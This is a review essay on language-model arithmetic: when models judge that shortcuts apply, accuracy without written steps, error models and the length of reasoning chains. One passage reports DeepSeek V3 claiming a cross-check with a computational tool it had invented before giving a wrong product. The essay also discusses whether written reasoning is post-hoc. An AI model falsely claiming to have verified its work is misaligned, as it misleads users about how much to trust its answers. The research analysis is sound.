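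Some of the "wrong" answers are defensible, though, because other published controls besides 47 × 40 also have the kind of shortcut that controls are supposed to lack. For example, 71 + 28 − 118 reduces to 99 − 118, and 33 × 87 equals 99 × 29, or 2,900 − 29. Saying that a shortcut applies is harder to defend on longer controls.

The question is also ambiguous when put to a language model. A model is fastest when it answers directly, which takes only a few tokens whatever the numbers are and could reasonably be called "mental math".

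Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the models over-rationalise: they can always come up with a plausible story about a shortcut. But the prompt told the models to answer first and explain afterwards, so the written explanations can't have produced their "yes" answers. A general tendency to agree would explain the results just as well.

Models did better at recognising a shortcut in a finished solution. GPT-4.1-mini correctly classified 91% of 80 solutions as shortcut or computation, and GPT-4o-mini classified 70% correctly. GPT-4o-mini got 94% of the shortcuts and 58% of the computations right, which implies that about a third of the solutions were shortcuts. Always answering "computation" would therefore have scored about 67%, nearly as high as GPT-4o-mini's score.

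This task is easier because the model is given the solution and doesn't have to find the shortcut itself. When it reads "(100 − 2) × 34", it only has to match that step to the description in the prompt, which lists estimation, cancellation and structural insight as signs of a shortcut.

### Writing new problems

Zhuang and colleagues also asked the models to write problems. Given a description of a shortcut category and one example, each model had to write a new problem where the shortcut works and a matching control where it doesn't. A program then ran six checks on each pair, covering the two answers, the presence of the shortcut in the problem, its absence from the control, the match between the two problems, and novelty and length. In 96 attempts each, Qwen3-30B passed all six checks 23 times (24%), Qwen3-8B 19, GPT-4.1-mini 17, GPT-4o-mini 9 and Llama-3.1-8B twice (2%).

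These rates are low partly because an attempt must pass every check. GPT-4.1-mini passed each of the five checks with separately reported rates between 67% and 80% of the time. If failures were independent, it would pass all five about 22% of the time, close to its actual combined rate of 18%. Two of the checks concern the answers, so a model can design a good pair and fail because it multiplied wrongly. Still, the most common failure was in the shortcut itself, which the program found missing in 33% to 62% of attempts.

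The published examples, which come from a category that involves rounding to a power of ten, raise doubts about the program. It rejected GPT-4o-mini's proposal of 4,800 × 2,100 because neither number is near a power of ten. That is a fair reading of the category, but the problem is still easy because the answer is 48 × 21, or 1,008, followed by four zeros. The model didn't follow the description, though it did find numbers that make the work short.

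The answer check seems too lenient. Qwen3-30B's pair is the only one of the five examples that passed everything, yet its control gives 4,321 × 5,678 as 24,537,538, when the correct product is 24,534,638. Four of the five control products are wrong, and the program accepted all four. It rejected GPT-4.1-mini's answer of 4,000,000 for 1,980 × 2,050, which is off by 1.5%. The accepted errors are all below 0.1%, so the program may allow a small margin. If it does so for every pair, the share of pairs with exact answers is lower than the reported rates.

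### Training on shortcut solutions

Training might help models judge when a shortcut applies. Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 200 others. They trained some versions to imitate shortcut solutions, long solutions or both. They trained others on pairs of solutions using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred solution more likely relative to the rejected one.

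The best Qwen3-8B version rose from 65% to 68% under the number-sense prompt, a gain of six problems out of 200 that could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B improved much more after training on both kinds of solution, from 21.5% to 37.5% under the ordinary step-by-step prompt.

Neither gain seems to come from using more shortcuts. Under the number-sense prompt, shortcut usage fell from 36.5% to 23.5% for the best Qwen3-8B version and from 44.5% to 16% for the improved Llama, even as Llama's accuracy under that prompt rose from 15.5% to 31.5%. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer shortcut solutions didn't raise its usage either (33.5%), and Llama used shortcuts about as often after imitating long solutions (59%) as after imitating short ones (57.5%).

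The models may have learned to use shortcuts more selectively, but these tests can't show it. They covered MATH problems and seven general benchmarks, with no matched problems that differ in whether a shortcut applies.

### Which method a model favours

Balter and colleagues studied method choice without asking the model about it. For each opening that announces a method, they computed the loss in Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-235B, which is the average of −log p over the opening's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token after the problem and the preceding tokens. A lower loss means the opening is more natural for the model. They then subtracted the loss of a neutral opening, "Let me solve this multiplication problem step by step", and got these results.

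| Opening | 30B, text | 30B, image | 235B, text | 235B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place-value decomposition | −0.51 | +0.92 | +1.47 | +1.46 |
| Rounding and correcting | −0.44 | +1.65 | +1.88 | +2.21 |
| Column multiplication | −0.44 | +0.98 | +2.34 | +2.27 |

Of the three methods, decomposition has the lowest loss in every column, but the neutral opening has a lower loss than all three except in the smaller model on text. Even there, decomposition's loss is 7.02, or a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100 per token. The probe therefore ranks sentences that the model would hardly ever write.

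Balter and colleagues reworded the openings to check that the preference wasn't just about wording. The share of problems where the favoured method was the one that took the least work changed by only a few points, and they take this as a sign that the probe is robust. This stability is weak evidence that the probe detects a choice based on the numbers, because the share was around a third both before and after. A model that favoured decomposition on every problem would also score about a third, since the three kinds of problem are about equally common.

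Both models' relative support for rounding rose on problems where rounding looks tempting but requires an awkward correction. The smaller model's rose from 26.5% to 34.5% and the larger model's from 12.4% to 15.6%, where 25% would mean no preference among the four openings. There were only 30 trap problems of all kinds, including these, but the shift suggests that the models respond to a number's appearance and not to the difficulty of the correction.

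The models were much better at telling a correct step from a wrong one than at matching methods to problems. Given two intermediate steps of the same form, both models assigned a higher probability to the correct step on every text problem. They could apparently follow all three methods, so an inability to carry out the methods does not fully explain why they matched them poorly to problems.

### Forcing one method

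Balter and colleagues then tried to push the models towards each method with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. They trained each adapter on roughly 850 worked solutions in one style, then tested all three on 144 new problems, for 432 comparisons per model. With the adapters, 1 answer improved and 113 got worse in the smaller model, while 4 improved and 117 got worse in the larger one. The unmodified models had solved 49% and 58% of the text problems, so on that basis the adapters spoiled about half of the answers that had been right.

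The researchers conclude that the original model has a well-tuned internal "router" that sends each problem to a suitable method, and that this works better than forcing the model to use any single method. This would parallel Siegler and Lemaire's finding that people do better when they can choose their method.

As a control, Balter and colleagues trained another adapter only on the format of worked solutions, with no method-specific arithmetic, and its effects were almost all harmful too. They acknowledge that the damage therefore isn't specific to forcing a method, but still describe it as a disruption of the model's routing. That description is hard to accept, because ordinary damage from narrow training would explain the same results without any router.

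The training problems were also much easier than the test problems. The published examples are 399 × 399, 99 × 40 and 79 × 78. Balter and colleagues measure difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, which gives 36 for 399 × 399. The test problems averaged 177, which is about the difficulty of multiplying two numbers of six or seven digits each. The decomposition adapter learned to split a number into tens and ones, which is enough for 99 but leaves almost all of a seven-digit number unsplit. Twelve of the smaller model's wrong answers and eight of the larger model's omitted partial products.

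The probe found no tendency to favour the method that suits the problem, which a good router should also produce. The adapters for different methods changed the weights in different directions, with less overlap than two adapters trained separately on the same method. But training on texts about different methods could cause that difference even if the original model never chooses between the methods.

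The router claim could still be right. If so, an adapter should do the least harm on problems that suit its method, and breaking down the 432 comparisons by problem type would help test this.

### Does poor judgement show a lack of understanding?

Zhuang and colleagues conclude more broadly from their tests that models can carry out shortcuts but don't understand when and why those shortcuts work. They hold that this understanding underlies human number sense.

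1. Anyone who understands why a shortcut works can tell which problems it fits.
2. The yes/no question and the problem-writing task measure that ability.
3. The models do badly on both.

Premise 1 has support in psychology. Gaschler, Vaterrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Spontaneous Usage of Different Shortcuts Based on the Commutativity Principle*, credit people with integrated conceptual knowledge who can spontaneously spot what they need to solve a problem efficiently, even in a new context. However, this standard applies to what people do while solving problems, not to how they answer questions about them.

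People's quick judgements about their own methods can also be unreliable. In experiments reported in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), people practised problems such as 23 × 27, then had to judge quickly whether they could recall an answer or would have to compute it. Their judgements correlated more strongly with how often they had seen the parts of the problem than with whether they knew the answer. A wrong judgement therefore doesn't show that someone didn't know the answer, and a model's "yes" when asked whether a shortcut applies should be treated with the same caution.

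Premise 2 is the weakest, because a model's answer to a yes/no question about speed may not reflect the choice it makes while solving a problem. Research on grammar shows that answers to questions can differ from more direct measurements. Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared the probabilities a model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its answer when asked which word comes next. Across their experiments, direct measurements of probability were generally as good as the answers or better. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

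*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) found the same kind of gap in 21 open models. Both methods gave accurate judgements of grammar, but they agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Asking was the more accurate method for models with at least 70 billion parameters, though.

SenseMath's results show a similar gap in arithmetic. When asked about controls, GPT-4.1-mini said 84% of the time that a faster way existed. Yet when it solved four-digit problems step by step, it used shortcuts almost only on strong items, so it distinguished between the two kinds of problem far better when solving them than when asked about them. The other four models also used shortcuts more on four-digit strong items than on controls, by 6 to 12 points, although the smallest difference could be due to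 chance.

Premise 3 is true of the scores, but the problem-writing scores depend on multiplication skill and the program's narrow definition of a shortcut as well as on judgement. The evidence that GPT-4.1-mini can't tell when a shortcut applies is therefore weak. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on four-digit controls fell as it used more shortcuts under the number-sense prompt. Those shortcuts were a bad choice made while solving problems, though the prompt encouraged them.

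It would be better to ask the model to compare two problems. Hu and Levy found that comparing a good sentence with a bad one revealed more of a model's knowledge than judging each sentence alone. SenseMath has matched items, so a test could ask a model whether 9,998 × 3,434 or 4,386 × 2,757 can be solved more quickly. A model that tends to answer yes to everything could still get that right.

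## Accuracy when the model writes only the answer

In this section, "shortcut" means a direct answer. It is hard to measure how often these answers are right, because whoever asks the question usually sees only the reply.

### Ruling out hidden work

A model told to write only the answer may still use hidden reasoning or a calculator. When Bie and colleagues gave this instruction for sums of up to 100 digits, every system except the one that could run code lost accuracy as the numbers got longer.

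The wording of a reply isn't good evidence of tool use either. *are llms any good at mental math*, S. Anand's blog post about an informal test of 50 models, reproduces DeepSeek V3's attempt at 1,234,567 × 8,901,234. After a long, muddled calculation, the reply mentions a cross-check with "a reliable computational tool". The model had made up the tool, and its final answer was wrong.

Researchers have better ways to control how a model answers than giving it instructions. They can switch off its reasoning mode in the settings of its API, the interface through which programs query it. They can begin the reply with "Answer:", so the model's next token has to start the number. They can cap the reply at a few tokens. If the model's weights are public, they can run it on their own machines, where no outside software can add a calculator. Few studies use all of these controls, so it matters which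 ones each study used.

### Small models limited to ten tokens

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) has the strictest control. It tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems. The prompt was little more than "47 × 36 =", and the model could write at most ten tokens, which is enough for a seven-digit answer with commas but not for the steps of a long multiplication. The problems ranged from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. They included every possible pair up to two digits each and random samples of the larger sizes.

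Under these conditions, accuracy is already low at three digits. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of products right with two-digit operands and 2.6% with three-digit ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 67% of problems right with one- or two-digit operands and 26.5% with three-digit ones. Models with more parameters didn't always score higher. Over the whole set, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 61% and Qwen3.5-2B scored 56%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 25%.

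Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, even among problems of the same size. They grouped the products by how many columns of the long multiplication pass on a carry. For example, 40 × 22 = 880 has no carries and 99 × 55 = 5,445 has three. The pattern held for every size with enough carry-free problems to compare.

### Larger models with reasoning switched off

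Much larger models do far better. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 of them multiply the same 1,000 random pairs of four-digit numbers. They told each model to answer immediately with just the number, and included ten solved examples without working in the prompt. They also switched reasoning off and, where the API allowed it, began the reply with "Answer:".

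| Model | Accuracy on 4-digit products (%) | "Answer:" supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 | yes |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | yes |
| GLM-5 | 42.2 | yes |
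| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 | no |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5 | yes |

The standard errors are at most 1.6 points, so chance explains very little of this spread. Baherwani and colleagues chose four digits because most models solve more than 90% of three-digit products without reasoning, while five-digit products are beyond frontier models, but they give no figures for five digits. Their claim is plausible for a model that scores 70% at four digits. For GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-397B, it would mean a drop from nearly perfect to failing with one more digit per operand, so five-digit results would be useful.

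The results for the three models without the "Answer:" prefix are less certain. Some models write out their reasoning despite being told to give only the answer, especially on hard problems. The researchers discarded these replies, which can make the remaining sample easier and raise the score. GPT-5.5's 98.5% may therefore be too high.

Qwen3.5-397B's score is uncertain for a different reason. The 99.3% comes from a copy that an outside company hosts. When the researchers ran the model themselves, it scored 90.6% on the same problems, making 94 mistakes instead of 7. They attribute the difference to how the company runs the model, which they couldn't control, and warn against reading the table as a ranking. Even 90.6% is high for a general-purpose model that writes no steps.

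*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested several models twice, once with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and once with reasoning at its highest setting. These are the results for multiplication.

| Model | Accuracy, lowest setting (%) | Tokens per problem, lowest setting | Accuracy, highest setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
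| GPT-5 | 14.2 | 21 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.2 | 22 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2 | 12 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 | 101 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 22 | 27.8 |

The scores at the lowest setting look much worse than those of Baherwani and colleagues, but the problems were longer. The 500 products included decimals, and the two operands together had 2 to 34 significant digits, in roughly equal proportions. If a model got every product right up to some combined length and none beyond it, GPT-5's score of 14% would put that limit at about six digits (two three-digit operands), and a score of 20% would put it at about eight (two four-digit operands). So the two studies agree fairly well on where direct answers stop working.

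The token counts help check whether the controls limited reasoning. GPT-5 has no setting that turns reasoning off completely, but it used only 21 tokens, about as many as Qwen3-235B with reasoning fully disabled, so it can't have done much hidden reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest setting still allowed 128 tokens of thinking, and it used about 100 tokens in total, enough to work through a small product. Kimi K2, which has no reasoning mode, averaged 13 tokens on addition and 78 on multiplication. It probably wrote out steps for some products despite the instruction not to, and its score of 23.2% was the highest in the low-reasoning group.

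The prompt also banned calculators and code, in capital letters. Kreitner and colleagues say they can't be sure that the commercial models followed the ban, so they treat the results as upper bounds. Tool use is very unlikely at the lowest setting, because a model with a calculator would not get 86% of products wrong, but it is a real possibility at the highest. GPT-5's rise in accuracy from 14% to 98% shows how much a hidden process can improve the answers when the replies look the same, but it doesn't prove that the process consisted only of reasoning. GPT-5 certainly produced a lot of hidden text at the highest setting, where it used 8,749 tokens per product.

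### Perfect scores up to nine digits

*LLM Mental Math* (Anand, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict all this. In a June 2026 update to Anand's informal test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Qwen 3.7 Plus missed one of its 35 answers, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10 right.

Hidden or visible steps most likely explain the difference between the two tests' results. Both tests included GPT-5.5, and its results agree at four digits. They differ only on longer numbers, where Baherwani and colleagues say frontier models fail without steps. Nothing in Anand's description suggests that he switched reasoning off. Although the phrase "mental math" suggests otherwise, the replies in his 2025 blog post show extensive working. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, for example, split 8,901,234 into 8,900,000 + 1,234, multiplied each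 part and added the results.

The test is also easier than a score of 35 out of 35 suggests. It has only seven products, each asked five times, so a model that can do one nine-digit product gets credit for five. Most of the numbers are runs of consecutive digits, such as 1,234 × 5,678. People often use these as examples, so a model may have memorized some of the answers. The improvement since May 2025, when no model was credited with solving the nine-digit product, is also uncertain, because Anand's program rounded the expected answer in that run and could have marked a correct reply wrong.

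A better test would be to give GPT-5.5 random products of five to nine digits with reasoning off, and publish the token counts. Nobody seems to have done this for the newest models either. The three models that got every product right in Mohsenvand's test could write out long solutions, so their accuracy without written steps is unknown.

### Arithmetic load

Digit count is a crude measure of difficulty. The column method needs sixteen digit products for 4,386 × 2,757 but only one for 4,000 × 2,000, if one skips the zeros. The measure of difficulty that Balter and colleagues use, called arithmetic load, therefore takes account of zeros:

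C = (total digits in both operands) × (non-zero digits in both operands).

47 × 36 has four digits, all non-zero, so C = 4 × 4 = 16. C is 8 × 8 = 64 for 4,386 × 2,757, 8 × 6 = 48 for 4,006 × 2,757, and 8 × 2 = 16 for 4,000 × 2,000.

Two n-digit operands without zeros have a load of 4n², exactly four times the number of digit products. More generally, if the operands have s and t non-zero digits, the column method needs st non-zero digit products, and

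st ≤ ((s + t) / 2)² ≤ C / 4.

So C/4 is an upper limit on the number of digit products, but the true number can be much lower. C is also 64 for 7 × 1,234,567, which takes seven digit products, not sixteen. C doesn't count carries either. It is 64 for 1,111 × 1,111, which has no carries, although Bolton and colleagues' results suggest that the lack of carries should make the problem easier. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that C is only a proxy, but they found that measures that also count carries predict accuracy only slightly better.

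Kreitner and colleagues rank multiplication problems by a sum over the operands' non-zero digits. That sum grows in proportion to operand size, while C and the work of long multiplication both grow with the square of operand size.

To turn load into a predicted accuracy, Balter and colleagues fit a logistic curve for each model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C)).

β₀ sets how well the model does on the easiest problems, and β₁, which is negative, sets how fast accuracy falls as the load C grows. The curve crosses 50% where β₀ + β₁C = 0, which gives C = −β₀/β₁. For GPT-5.4, β₀ is 11.08 and β₁ is −0.161, so the crossing is at about 69. The next table gives the load at the crossing for problems typed as numerals, along with the accuracy each curve implies for operands without zeros.

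| Model | Load at 50% | 3 digits, C = 36 | 4 digits, C = 64 | 5 digits, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 86% | 18% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

In Balter and colleagues' tests, every model's accuracy falls to 50% at a load equivalent to between 3.6 and 4.3 digits per operand. Baherwani and colleagues found similar results with reasoning off, including the collapse at five digits. Balter and colleagues don't report excluding written or hidden steps, so their accuracies may include answers worked out in steps. But the similarity suggests that most of the models did little work before answering.

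Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, so the researchers extended the range to 400. Its accuracy began to slip only at around 360, the load of a problem such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. But it clearly did a lot of work before answering. It used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on each set of problems that they finished in minutes. Its results are therefore little evidence of how accurate it would be if it answered directly.

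The curves may not apply to other sets of problems. Qwen3-VL-30B's curve predicts almost no correct answers at a load of 177, yet the model solved 49% of the problems in the method-choice tests, where the average load was 177. Those tests may have mixed very easy and very hard problems, and their limit of 2,048 tokens allowed the model to write out steps. Either could explain the difference.

### If every step could fail independently

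The simplest explanation for the decline is that each step carries a small risk of error. Suppose a calculation has N steps, each step fails with probability p regardless of the others, and a single failure spoils the answer. One step succeeds with probability 1 − p, two succeed with probability (1 − p)², and so on, which gives

P(correct) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

Balter and colleagues mention this formula as a possible reason for the decline. Counting only digit products as steps, an error rate of 1% gives these accuracies:

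- 4-digit operands, 16 products: 0.99^16 = 85%
- 8-digit operands, 64 products: 0.99^64 = 53%
- 16-digit operands, 256 products: 0.99^256 = 8%

So a process that is 99% reliable at each step will rarely get a 16-digit product right. To get 90% of them right, it would have to fail less than once in 2,400 steps. The formula helps explain why long calculations go wrong even when every step is easy.

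A fixed error rate per digit product describes direct answers badly. GPT-5.4's fitted accuracy is 99.5% on three-digit operands, 68% on four-digit operands and 0.6% on five-digit operands. These correspond to error rates of 0.06%, 2.4% and 18% per digit product, a rise of about 300-fold.

Bolton and colleagues' results for Gemma-4-E2B, where the token limit rules out written steps, show the same problem. The last column shows what accuracy would be for larger operands if the error rate per digit product stayed at about 20%, the rate that gives 40% accuracy for two-digit operands.

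| Digits in the operands | Digit products | Actual accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 18% | 25% |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 11.6% | 16% |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 2.6% | 13% |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 0.8% | 6% |

Accuracy falls by more than three quarters from two-by-four multiplication, which takes eight single-digit products, to three-by-three, which takes nine. Arithmetic load doesn't explain this drop either, since the larger size needs only one more product. Both sizes have six digits in total and, with random digits, the same number of zeros on average. One difference is that the middle column of a three-by-three multiplication has three digit products to add, while no column of a two-by-four multiplication has more than two. The model may struggle to add up a tall column in a single pass, but these figures alone aren't enough to confirm that.

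An error rate of 20% per digit product is also hard to believe. Gemma's overall score of 28.8% implies that it solved about 95% or more of the problems with a one-digit operand, so it rarely gets single-digit products wrong. Most of the errors must come from combining the products, unless the model doesn't compute them separately at all.

Other research also contradicts the assumption that every step is equally likely to fail. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that errors in sums cluster where the amount coming from the lower columns is close to the point where a carry changes. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that models have particular trouble with the middle digits of products.

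### Why a smooth curve doesn't reveal the method

A smooth decline in accuracy as the number of steps grows does not show that the model carries out those steps, because very different processes produce similar curves. Suppose a model uses internal heuristics to get the first three and last two digits of every product right, and guesses the rest. Two n-digit operands usually give a product of 2n digits, so for three digits or more the model would be right about once in 10^(2n−5) tries. The logarithm of that accuracy falls in a straight line as the operands get longer, even though the model never computes the middle digits. If a model did carry out N steps, with an independent chance p of error at each, its accuracy would be (1 − p)^N, and the logarithm of that also falls in a straight line as steps are added.

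Averaging also makes accuracy curves smoother. A model might always solve products with few carries and always fail on those with many. If longer operands tend to produce more carries, its average accuracy will decline gradually as operands get longer.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) give a more careful account of the decline in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. The models had reasoning switched on in every test, so the results apply to worked solutions, not direct answers. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent errors fits such data poorly.

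In their account, the network's attention mechanism, which picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one, also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. This causes small errors that add up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. They treat the total error as having q components, each drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows as c^α, where c is the length of the text.

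Raju and Netrapalli's curve stays near 100% at short lengths and then drops quickly, while the independent-error curve starts to fall at once. With one component, α = 1, and a threshold of 20/c standard deviations, their curve gives an accuracy of 99.99% at length 5, 95% at length 10, 68% at length 20 and 38% at length 40. The independent-error formula with the same 68% at length 20 gives 91% at length 5, 83% at length 10 and 47% at length 40.

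Their curve fits the multiplication results well for all three models, but the fit doesn't show how the errors arise. With α = 1, the small errors push in the same direction and add up. With α = 1/2, they are unrelated and partly cancel out. Across all the tasks and models, the two versions fit equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives small values of q, which they can interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens. That choice is reasonable, but it isn't based on the accuracies themselves.

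The most informative result may be that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition didn't follow the curve at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and spelled out a digit-by-digit procedure. With that prompt, the model's accuracy followed the curve. This supports their suspicion, although besides changing the method, the new prompt made the model write out every intermediate result.

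## How much working models write, and whether the answer depends on it

In this section, "shortcut" means a direct answer unless a source uses the word differently. A model that is free to choose how much working to write can write a little or a lot, and longer numbers give it more to write. Its answer may not depend on that working, since it could write out a full column addition and still get the answer some other way.

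### Thousands of tokens for one calculation

Kreitner and colleagues first reported in October 2025 that models average 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation at the highest reasoning setting. That range includes operations much harder than addition. GPT-5's average for exponentiation, 28,086 tokens, is near the top. Addition (which includes subtraction here) and multiplication usually took fewer tokens.

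| Model | Tokens per addition | Tokens per multiplication | Products right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 708 | 1,820 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3,899 | 5,789 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5,515 | 6,921 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3,779 | 8,749 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,761 | 11,901 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3,084 | 13,698 | 27.8 |

Multiplying two numbers with p digits in total takes at most (p/2)² digit products. This maximum averages about 104 over the lengths in this test, which range from 2 to 34 total digits. So GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote at least 17 tokens for each digit product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote at least 130. Gemini still had the lowest accuracy of the six models.

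Kreitner and colleagues don't split these averages by number of digits, so the averages don't show how the working grows as numbers get longer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in Olmo-3, an open model with an ordinary version and a reasoning version. The reasoning version's output grew more than proportionally with the number of digits, and became so long that Dalton used the ordinary version instead. The output from a single pass through the columns should grow only in proportion, so the model must have been doing something more, most likely repeated checking.

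### DeepSeek-R1 on longer and longer products

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) has the most detailed evidence on length and operand size. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 40 multiplication problems of each operand size, six times each, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The researchers sorted the solutions for each size into five groups by length and compared the groups' accuracy.

R1 always got the product right when the operands had up to six digits, however much it wrote. It almost always failed when they had more than 12. Solution length was related to accuracy only for operands of 7 to 11 digits, where accuracy rose with length at first and then fell considerably for the longest solutions.

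R1 itself determined the length of each solution, so this result doesn't show whether too much working causes mistakes or mistakes cause more working. If R1 gets one partial product wrong and a later check produces a different total, it will redo the work, which makes the solution longer. The 40 problems of each size also differ in difficulty, and those with more carries could produce both longer solutions and more errors.

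*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* offers two explanations for the drop. R1 may take a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and end with a different one. The additional working causes the error only in the second case.

Measuring the effect of extra length requires controlling the length, which the same study did for grade-school word problems by cutting off R1's reasoning at fixed limits. Without a limit, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens per problem, and cutting its output nearly in half didn't reduce accuracy much. So a lot of the working on easy problems was unnecessary, though this doesn't show that it was harmful. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on multiplication of long numbers.

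The 32,000-token limit probably doesn't explain R1's failures beyond 12 digits. Multiplying two 13-digit numbers takes 169 digit products, and the limit allows about 190 tokens for each. The three strongest models in Mohsenvand's test, all newer than R1, had about the same limit and got every product of up to 20 digits right.

### Thirteen solutions for 2 + 3

Reasoning models write far more than a small sum needs. In an example from *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), R1 wrote 619 tokens to add 1 and 2, when 17 would have been enough. The response counts apples and fingers, then moves on to the number line and set theory.

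Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to add 2 and 3. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, ran to 901 tokens and reached the answer 13 times, the first time in 39 tokens. The model later checked the sum by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals.

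Chen and colleagues then counted the solutions in responses to three sets of mathematics problems, treating each part of a response that stated an answer as one solution. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution gave it.

R1 still wrote more on harder problems, averaging 845 tokens on elementary word problems and 2,704 on competition problems. It went over easy and hard problems about equally often, with an average of 4.5 and 4.3 solutions respectively, so the length of each solution grew from about 190 tokens to about 630. Solving 2 + 3 several times is wasteful, but a second pass is a sensible precaution for an eleven-digit product because one wrong carry spoils the answer, even if the second pass usually confirms the first.

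### Do models give up early on very long numbers?

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models tend to write disproportionately long reasoning chains for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. If that held for arithmetic, the working should become sparser as operands get very long.

There is little direct evidence that a model's answer depends on how much working it writes. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that, on hard competition problems, reasoning models often abandon a promising approach too early, and switch approaches more often in responses that turn out wrong. This may not apply to long multiplication, where the method is obvious and the difficulty is carrying it out, because competition problems offer many possible approaches and it is often unclear which will work.

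In SenseMath, GPT-4.1-mini may have skipped more steps on longer numbers, but the tight token limit left little room to write them out. Dalton's reasoning model instead wrote more and more as the numbers got longer.

Token counts by operand size would help show whether models skip steps as numbers get longer. Multiplying two 8-digit numbers takes 64 digit products, and multiplying two 16-digit numbers takes 256, so a model that writes them all out in the same style should need about four times as many tokens. If its output only doubles, it has either left steps out or written them more briefly, and a reader could tell which from the text.

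### The same answer without the steps

Suppose a model works through 264 + 964 in writing and gets 1,228, then gives 1,228 again when told to answer at once. The second answer suggests that the model didn't need the written steps, but it doesn't show that the steps had no effect on the answer it gave after writing them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this idea to measure whether a model's written reasoning is "post-hoc", meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is fixed. They recorded how often a range of Anthropic models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, gave the same answer with and without written steps.

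Some of the tasks Lanham and colleagues used were additions of 2, 4, 8 or 16 operands, each with two or three digits, so the bigger problems had more numbers to add rather than longer ones. For 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34, the largest model added the numbers in pairs, wrote 181 + 140 + 79 + 92, and got 492. Larger models gave the same answer with and without written steps more often than smaller ones, and each model did so more often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign of more post-hoc reasoning, and suggested that anyone who needs trustworthy explanations may have to choose a less capable model.

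A simpler explanation is that a sum has only one right answer, so a model that is usually right both with and without steps will usually give the same answer both times. If its accuracy is a without steps and b with them, the share of identical answers must be at least a + b − 1. At 95% accuracy both with and without steps, at least 90% of the answers match, however the steps affect the model's answers. If accuracy is 20% without steps and 70% with them, at most 20% of problems can have matching right answers, and any other matches would be cases where the model made the same mistake twice. Accuracy is higher for larger models and easier sums, so the share of identical answers would rise in both cases even if every model used its steps in the same way.

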